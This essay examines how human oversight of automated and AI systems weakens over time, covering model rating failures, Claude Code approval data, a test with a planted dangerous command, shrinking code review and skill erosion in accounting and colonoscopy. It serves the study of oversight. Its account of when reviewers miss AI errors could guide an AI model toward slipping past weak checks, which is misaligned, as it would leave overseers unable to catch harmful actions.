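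Finally, dividing the work among specialists left nobody responsible for the whole. Mathematicians built the simulation, which few others understood. Analysts set parameters by judgement where data were missing, and committees decided how much weight to give the results. Roger Stein, one of the subprime model's developers, warned in a 2007 email that ad hoc rules were making the models "ape analysts' expectations". Someone complained in another email that year that committee chairs had given inconsistent guidance on the extra cushion a bond needed for a AAA rating, ranging from 10 per cent to a third of the bond's size.

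Human judgement was therefore present throughout, and it sometimes made matters worse. The committee could override the model, a power people usually want humans to keep. On one deal with Citigroup, it used that power to accept a smaller cushion than the subprime model had indicated. The model was already too optimistic, and Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches less than a year later.

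The four mechanisms may describe how Moody's avoided the central question better than they explain why. Issuers paid the firm for its ratings, so it had a commercial reason not to look too hard for a national fall in house prices. Its chief credit officer testified that years of success may have led managers to fine-tune the system to make it cheaper and more profitable. Omidvar and colleagues also chose Moody's as an extreme case and did not compare it with an agency that adapted in time. Their study shows that a firm can adjust a system often and still fail to correct it, but not how often this happens.

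### Why a busy model team proves little

A manager cannot tell from the presence of the four mechanisms alone whether trouble is coming, because, as Omidvar and colleagues accept, the mechanisms work adequately when the environment changes only a little. A manager reviewing the rating routine early in 2006 would have seen a second new model on the way, fresh economic data every quarter and committees arguing over individual deals. The system would have looked closely supervised, and a firm that was really correcting its model would have looked much the same.

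Until the end of 2006, the firm's committees judged a new security mainly by comparing it with earlier pools they had rated. This could reveal that a rating was out of line with past practice, but if past practice was wrong, following it would repeat the error.

Checking ratings against actual losses would have been much better, but even this would have failed for a while. Omidvar and colleagues count 34 impairments, cases where a security ran into serious trouble, in 2003, 24 in 2004 and 1,504 in 2007. While house prices were rising, struggling borrowers could often avoid default by taking out a new loan to repay the old one. In 2004, an honest comparison of predictions with outcomes might therefore have reassured everybody just as lending standards were getting worse.

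It is more useful to ask which assumption a change tested, and what result would have made the firm abandon that assumption. Loading the latest quarter's data tests very little. Running the model with a 30 per cent fall in national house prices would have tested the assumption that mattered most, even though nobody in 2004 could have said how likely such a fall was.

Suppose the provider of the triage score recalibrates it every month against records of which patients went to intensive care. If doctors send patients there partly because the score is high, each recalibration will seem to confirm that the score is accurate. The provider would log twelve updates a year, none of which could reveal an error in the score. To find one, the hospital would need a measure of how ill patients were that did not depend on the score, such as a later review of their records by doctors who could not see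 the score.

### When the provider replaces the model

The users Tyre and Orlikowski studied could modify their own technology. An organisation that builds a routine around a provider's chatbot or agent often has less control, because the provider can choose when to replace the underlying model. On 13 February 2026, for example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model it had released in 2024, from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. Firms whose staff used the model in ChatGPT had to switch to another, while firms that had built their own software on it could keep using it for the time being through OpenAI's programming interface.

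Ordinary software has caused similar disruptions. *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes*, a 2018 study, describes an automatic Skype upgrade that stopped the program working on clinical computers in Britain's National Health Service until an administrator reauthorised it. Staff had to hold some remote clinics by telephone, which was inconvenient, but everybody could see that something had changed.

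A replacement language model usually keeps answering requests, so its effects are easier to miss. Suppose triage nurses use a chatbot to summarise patients' notes. The old model tended to leave out the doses of medicines, so the nurses always looked them up. The new one includes doses but occasionally gets one wrong. The nurses like the fuller summaries and stop looking doses up. The summaries are better on average and the official procedure hasn't changed, but the nurses no longer make a check that protected patients.

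Replacing a model might also reopen the adaptation window. This is an inference from Tyre and Orlikowski's finding that unexpected events and new discoveries led to later changes. Their study did not cover technology that a provider replaces remotely. The inference is plausible because a model's retirement gives its users a deadline and a reason to test prompts, question old workarounds and ask whether they still want the system for this task. It may also give a manager grounds to request staff time that would have seemed wasteful a month earlier.

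A deadline can just as easily have the opposite effect. Most teams with two weeks to move will try to make the new model behave like the old one, and will consider the move a success if nobody notices the difference. They would then carry over the old assumptions, much as Moody's carried the simulation from its first M3 model into the subprime version. Other disruptions, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude, could create the same pressure to restore normal service as fast as possible.

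Managers can plan for these episodes. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that several leading Japanese organisations showed the same bursts of adaptation as European and American firms, but their managers actively exploited them. For an AI system, managers would decide in advance what to do when a provider announces a replacement. The work would have to start before the old model disappears, because after that the hospital can no longer run both models on the same patients' notes to see where they differ. If two weeks is too short for that comparison, the hospital could keep a set of old notes and summaries ready, or negotiate a longer notice period in its contract.

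Staff would also need time away from their usual work, since production pressure helped to stop changes the first time. They could use it to go through a list of known faults and workarounds and check whether each workaround is still needed with the new model. Someone would have to keep the list up to date between replacements, because people forget what they have learned to tolerate. Someone with authority over the whole routine should attend, to prevent the divided responsibility that caused problems at Moody's. That person should be free to decide that the hospital will not use the new model for this task. In Europe, they may also have to consider whether the replacement is a "significant change" that brings an older system under the AI Act.

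A single meeting before the switch would be too early to catch every problem. In *Repairing Routines*, Kahrau studied a German bank that replaced a custom-built system after more than thirty years, using interviews and observations from before the new system went live, immediately afterwards and six months later. The same timing would suit a hospital. The first review would record how people work with the old model, and the second would catch obvious failures. By the third, the nurses would have settled into new habits, and a reviewer could check whether anyone still looks up the doses.

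## How checking of AI output changes with experience

People tend to check an AI system less as they get used to it being right. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room staff call this automation complacency. Operators monitor a machine too loosely because it has worked well so far, especially when they have other tasks. A related tendency, automation bias, is to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Checking less is often sensible, because a nurse who looked up every dose in a thousand correct summaries would spend hours and find no errors. It becomes a problem for oversight when people stop catching the errors that remain.

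Professional experience does not stop people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced readers. However, the experiment did not follow anyone over months. The best evidence on how checking changes with use comes from software development, where coding agents have many regular users and log what those users approve, reject and interrupt.

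### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest dataset covers Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the developer. Anthropic calls each of these stretches of work a turn. In early 2026 the agent asked permission for each action by default, but users could let it run for a whole session without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval.

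Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased, from about 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each of the agent's steps to letting it run, watching for trouble and stepping in when needed. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt. Some evidence supports this view. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work, which counts of approvals and interruptions would miss. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and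 December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

The same figures could also mean that people were checking less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

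The comparison may also partly reflect who became an experienced user. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how many of the agent's mistakes users failed to stop, which Anthropic did not measure. Its data also cover only one product, in a field where people can test the output by running it. The company has an interest in the answer, since it concludes from these findings that governments should not require people to approve every action.

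*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, shows why counting interventions is not enough to assess oversight. Claude Code users asked for corrections after about 46 per cent of prompts, about as often when they left all the coding to the agent ("vibe coding") as when they wrote some themselves. Yet vibe coding introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, against 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. Users were evidently correcting problems they could see, and most people cannot spot a security flaw by running a program.

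### Tests that planted the errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later in 2026, reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. These figures fit the less reassuring reading, since people may be reading plans carefully but clicking through commands. However, most commands are routine and safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

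Anthropic therefore ran a test in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

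The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files the agent might delete. If the people who clicked fastest also saw the most requests, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. The test also measured a decline within one session, which may not continue over months. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default on most of its plans from 14 August. Still, the rejection rate for plainly dangerous commands was only 13.6 per cent, and these reservations would have to matter a great deal to make that reassuring.

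A smaller experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), compared familiarity with agents to knowledge of the task. It gave 36 people a coding agent and six Python programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks supplied with the task in two, and in the other two passed those checks but contained a hidden defect, such as a mishandled special case. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

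Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. Programming skill helped, with advanced programmers fixing it 57 per cent of the time, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though the advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating to an agent did not seem to teach people how to check its work.

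Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of 43 failed attempts (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, as they spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged supervision by counting clicks and messages could easily mistake the most careful reviewers for idle ones.

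Reviewing an agent's code is different from approving its actions. A developer might read every line the agent writes but barely glance at a request to delete a folder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether care in one task carries over to the other.

### When there is too much to review

Even careful reviewers can run out of time. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months with the help of AI. Productivity was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In the final month, average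 output per active developer was 2.09 times its level in early 2025. Output had barely changed when the target was announced, but it rose as individual developers started using AI and kept using it.

Review changed a great deal over the same period.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
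| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment, so commented review covered a much smaller share of the code. Pull requests with no human review grew fastest. If their share rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total roughly tripled, their number rose roughly ninefold.

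Reviewers do not seem to have been simply complacent. AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. The company's main problem was a shortage of reviewers' time, and it responded by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Training reviewers to be more vigilant would therefore have helped only a little.

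The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers can reverse a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues caution that their measures would miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Their findings come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found something similar in open-source software, where most pull requests that people produced with AI were closed without explicit review.

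### When people drift away from the system

With longer use, people can also return to their own judgement. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a statistical risk score when setting bail. In a 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases, Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their bail decisions significantly at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

Falling agreement between judges and the scores does not by itself show that oversight has improved, even if it might ease fears of blind obedience. Judges who return to habit are not necessarily checking the scores, and could have departed from accurate ones as often as from inaccurate ones.

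Overrides are more encouraging when they target errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania in 2020, where call screeners used a tool that predicted the risk to a child to help decide which reports to investigate. The screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the screeners were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

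The screeners probably did well because they had other evidence, including what the caller had told them. A developer who has not read the files an agent is about to change has much less to check the agent's request against. Both studies show that deference does not always grow with experience, but they covered predictive tools from before generative AI that scored each case, so they are weak evidence of how often people resist agents.

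### Why rare errors make checking expensive

Economics gives another reason why people check less as a system improves. Suppose a check costs a reviewer effort worth c, the output is wrong with probability p, and catching an error earns her b. On average she gains p × b from a check, so checking pays only when

p × b > c, or equivalently b > c ÷ p

If checking an output takes £1 worth of effort and 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, the reward for catching an error must exceed £20 to make checking worthwhile. If the system improves until only 0.5 per cent are wrong, the reward must exceed £200. The reward could be money, professional pride or relief at avoiding blame.

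The hospital may benefit from checks that are not worthwhile to the nurse. Suppose a check costs £1, an uncaught error costs the hospital £5,000, and catching one is worth £50 to the nurse. When 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, a check is worth £2.50 to her on average, so she makes it. At 0.5 per cent it is worth only 25p to her, so she stops checking, although each check would still save the hospital £25 on average. The hospital should want her to stop only when fewer than one output in 5,000 is wrong.

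Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable an AI system is, the more an organisation must pay people to oversee it consistently.

Better AI could make oversight unaffordable when the hospital cannot tell who caught an error. If it can tell, it can reward the nurse for each error she catches, and in the simple model this costs no more as errors become rarer. A £200 reward for one case in 200 costs an average of £1 per case, the same as a £20 reward for one case in 20. But often the hospital learns only that a case ended badly. If it instead pays the nurse for every case that ends without an error, skipping a check loses her the payment only when the output was wrong. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent and a check that takes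 £1 of effort, the payment would again have to exceed £200, and the hospital would owe it on nearly every case.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation in this position may sensibly delay adopting the system, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A system with predictable weak spots is a more attractive option. If every error fell within a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate there would be 5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent overall, and a reward just above £20 would again be enough. But this works only if reviewers can recognise the risky cases, and a chatbot's invented fact may look much like a correct one.

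### How a team comes to accept skipped checks

The incentive model describes one person's decision, but checking is also something a group teaches its members. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how groups change their idea of what is safe. The book is about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven people, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and they came to treat a certain amount of damage as an acceptable risk.

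Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked consistent with the last to the people involved, and the departure was obvious only to outsiders who compared the end of the process with its beginning. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The same could happen at the hypothetical triage desk. Suppose a rule requires nurses to examine each patient before opening the risk score. On a busy night they open the score first, and no patient comes to harm. They do it again on the next busy night, then on quiet ones. A nurse who joins the following year learns from her colleagues to open the score first, and has no reason to think anyone has lowered a standard.

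A run of nights without visible harm is weak evidence that skipping checks is safe. Suppose 0.5 per cent of scores are wrong, and one in ten wrong scores leads to noticed harm if unchecked. Each skipped check then carries a 0.05 per cent risk of noticed harm. A team that skips 100 checks has about a 95 per cent chance (0.9995 to the power of 100) of seeing no harm, so most teams would conclude that skipping was safe. A team that skips 1,000 checks would still have about a 61 per cent chance of reaching the same conclusion.

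Not every decline in human checking fits this pattern. By Anthropic's count in August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests, but some employers may allow this. The company that He and colleagues studied moved review to AI systems partly as a matter of policy. Managers can examine a policy and reverse it if it turns out badly. A change that nobody decided on is much harder to reverse, because the people who would have to object regard the current practice as normal.

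### What an agreement rate hides

Managers who want to know whether people still check a system often look at the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the system's output. Spain's VioGén system shows how little this rate can reveal. Police have used it since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers answer a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that guides how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. In a 2022 audit, the research organisation Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic result in about 95 per cent of cases.

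Some critics see the agreement rate as proof that police defer to the machine. They may be right, but officers who considered every case carefully would also mostly agree with a system that was usually correct. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Those ratings missed a fatal danger, but the agreement rate cannot show whether the officers had looked for it.

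Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. One reviewer examines the cases carefully and catches 400 of the errors, but also overrides 95 correct decisions. A second overrides 5 per cent of cases at random, and a third accepts everything.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Reviewer who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 400 | 25 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 475 | 500 |
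| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 95 | 475 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 95.05% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong final decisions | 195 | 950 | 500 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have almost the same agreement rate, but the careful reviewer cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half, while the random one nearly doubles it. An organisation legally required to have people review its decisions could truthfully report a 95 per cent agreement rate for either reviewer.

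Changes in the agreement rate over time are just as ambiguous. If reviewers agree with the AI's output 95 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent after two years, the provider may have improved the model, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the output.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Seeded tests are a better measure. The organisation inserts cases whose correct answers it knows, some containing errors, and counts how many errors reviewers catch. Airports have long done this by projecting images of fictional weapons into x-rays of passengers' bags. With 100 planted errors, the careful reviewer in the example would catch about 80 and the random one about 5. The test also needs correct cases, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

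Planted errors can also strengthen the incentive to check. If 0.5 per cent of real outputs are wrong and the hospital adds enough planted errors to bring the total to 5 per cent, the reward per caught error needed to make a £1 check worthwhile falls from £200 to £20. The hospital can also verify when a checker catches a planted error, so it no longer has to pay for every case that appears to have gone well.

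The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some reason to think results from such tests could make people more careful. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. But every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a failure they could see, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a test once a year would do little to keep people alert.

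Seeded tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a hospital that seeds wrong doses will not learn whether nurses notice a missing allergy. They suit work done from records better than work done face to face, since a triage nurse would realise at once that an invented patient was not in the waiting room. The organisation must also remove each planted error before anyone acts on it.

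Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. A hospital could pool results across the team, but it could not then tell which reviewers had stopped paying attention.

A low score also doesn't show whether reviewers failed to look at the case properly or looked but lacked the skill to see what was wrong. The time they spent on it is a clue worth recording, because more frequent tests might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

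## How relying on AI erodes the skill needed to check it

A reviewer can examine every case carefully and still miss errors because she no longer knows the work well enough to recognise them. People keep up that knowledge largely by doing the work, which the AI system now does for them. Three skills are at risk: doing the task, spotting errors in the system's output, and taking over when the system fails. A person can keep one and lose another. At the hypothetical triage desk, a nurse might still sort a quiet queue well without the risk score. But she might not notice that a score is too low for a patient with kidney disease, or she might lose control of a full waiting room when the software fails.

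### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave those operators to do the tasks that could not be automated, watch the machine, and take over when something goes wrong. The operators must handle the rare, hard cases without the everyday practice that used to prepare them.

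Taking over from a machine requires practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a novice. She may also be unable to tell whether the original fault or her own poor control is causing the swings. Because she takes over only when something is already wrong, she needs to be more skilled than average.

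Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, which people retain by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called over from another task in an emergency has no time to do this.

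If an organisation installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person may be unable to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

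She draws on research into industrial operators and does not measure how much skill people lose. Her argument also applies less directly to people who have time to think, such as an accountant who can look up a rule, than to a pilot who may have only seconds. But it predicts that skill erosion can stay hidden for as long as the system works, so one of the best times to study it is when an organisation takes a system away.

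### The accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case, which the researchers found by accident. In 2016 they were interviewing staff at a northern European accounting firm about automation in general when three accountants said they were struggling to do part of their job without software that the firm had withdrawn. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the company that made the software, and followed events until 2020.

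The work concerned fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars. A business spreads the cost of an asset over several years, but its accounts and its tax return may spread it differently. For example, if the accounts deduct €10,000 for a machine in its first year and the tax return deducts €25,000, somebody must keep track of the €15,000 difference. If nobody does so for several years, it becomes very hard to find out why the figures don't match.

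From 2008, the firm used specialised software that calculated these amounts and produced a finished tax report. The researchers use "cognitive automation" for both rule-based software and machine learning, and this system appears to have been rule-based. It worked so well that questions from the tax authorities, once routine, almost stopped.

In 2015 managers replaced the old software with a general accounting system to put the whole firm on one platform. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the staff had not known that the old software did this. The firm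 had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors.

The firm had taken sensible precautions. The software could show the logic behind its calculations, its maker explained changes in the law and offered training, and the designated colleague passed on what they had learned. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One often tuned out during the internal training, and another copied the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax agency. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance on the software, because people knew they could look something up if they needed to. An organisation that counts on explanations to keep staff informed should check whether anyone reads them.

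### How the loss feeds itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain these events with system dynamics, a method that represents a process as a set of feedback loops. The accountants had two ways to make a burdensome task easier. They could practise until they were good at it, which took time, or hand it to the software, which helped at once. Handing it over started a loop:

1. The accountants relied on the software, which gave them correct reports.
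2. They came to assume that all was well.
3. They stopped following its calculations, keeping up with tax law and checking its reports.
4. They forgot some of what they knew and did not learn what had changed.
5. The task became harder for them to do unaided, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

Nobody notices the last step while the software is running. At this firm, it became obvious after the software was withdrawn, when the accountants pleaded with managers to add the automatic functions to the new system.

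Managers' decisions created a second loop. The software saved time and reduced errors, so the firm performed better and managers saw no reason to insist on training. They encouraged most accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and never assessed their skills. With less training, staff understood the work less well and depended more on the software. A manager who monitored speed, errors and complaints would have seen all three improve while the firm was losing its ability to work without the system. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, discovered the problem when she asked an accountant where some figures had come from and the accountant cited the software's report.

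The firm did recover. Staff studied old files to work out what the software had done, attended compulsory courses and wrote manuals. By mid-2017, roughly two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

The study is good evidence that the accountants could no longer do the task or take it over without help. It is weaker evidence on whether they could have spotted the software's errors, because the software made so few. But they failed to notice that their own later reports were incomplete, which gives some reason to doubt it. The study covers one firm and relies on people's recollections, and nobody tested the accountants before or during the seven years.

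### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured doctors' performance before and after they started using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and switched it on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

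The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before the system arrived and three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after it arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a small decline to a very large one. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, among other factors.

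It is much less certain that the AI system caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, but the study had no record of how long they searched. The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck, so it would tend to fall anyway.

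With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had AI. This is puzzling because many randomised trials report that AI helps doctors find adenomas. The doctors may have begun to search less well even with AI, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A difference in patients would also explain part of the fall in the detection rate in unaided examinations.

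Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period were unaided, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like fading attention than lost skill. Attention might return as soon as doctors learned about the problem, whereas the accountants needed about two years to relearn their work.

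### What later studies found

The best direct test since then found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

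| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, they did about as well as before they had it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, so there was no clear sign that they had lost skill or learned anything lasting. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed throughout.

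The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. It had no separate control group either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range extends to a fall from 28 per cent to roughly 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a real loss could be mostly confined to small growths, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change in Poland.

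*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published in October 2025, describes a longer Japanese study in which Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the more urgent problem is how doctors perform with AI switched on, which a test of their unaided skill would not reveal.

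In a reply to letters about the Polish study, its authors wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. The overall evidence on experienced doctors is similarly preliminary.

### Spotting the system's errors

Oversight depends most on the skill of spotting the AI's errors. These colonoscopy studies measured what doctors found without AI, but not how often doctors noticed that the AI had missed a growth or marked healthy tissue.

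Some indirect evidence suggests that people need to be good at a task to check it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skill at programming helped people fix hidden defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

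If skill at a task helps people find errors, losing that skill should make them worse at checking. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same kinds of error in the work people check before and after a long period of AI use, then comparing them with similar people who kept doing the task without AI. They would also have to record how long people spent checking, to avoid mistaking inattention for lost skill.

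### People who never learn the task

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget anything. Suppose 20 nurses learned to triage before the hospital introduced the risk score. Each year a fifth of the nurses leave, at random, and the hospital replaces them with nurses who have only ever worked with the score. After five years about seven of the original nurses remain, and after ten years about two. The hospital may still state in its policy that nurses can run the desk without the software, but each year fewer of them have done it.

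As early as 1983, Bainbridge warned that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Two accountants in the study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues joined their department around the time it adopted the software. They could handle standard cases but never learned the subject as deeply as a colleague with 15 years at the firm. Yet they were legally responsible for many clients' records.

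Trainees also have limited time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, citing Beane (2019), note that experts who need both traditional and technological skills may have to choose which to develop. For a junior employee, the technological skills are the easy choice, because managers can see how well she uses the new system but won't find out whether she could manage without it until it fails.

In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainee endoscopists will learn to look for the AI's marks rather than polyps. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and formal assessments of unaided skill. The Norwegian results do not show whether beginners need these measures, because even the less experienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

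### When a skill can safely lapse

Some skills are not worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that few people need to change gear by hand once cars do it automatically, and that maintaining obsolete skills takes time from learning useful ones. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this reallocation harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

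Even the accounting firm's experience can support this view. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The firm worked faster for seven years, then went through a difficult period of relearning. The savings may well have outweighed the difficulty of relearning, though nobody has published a calculation.

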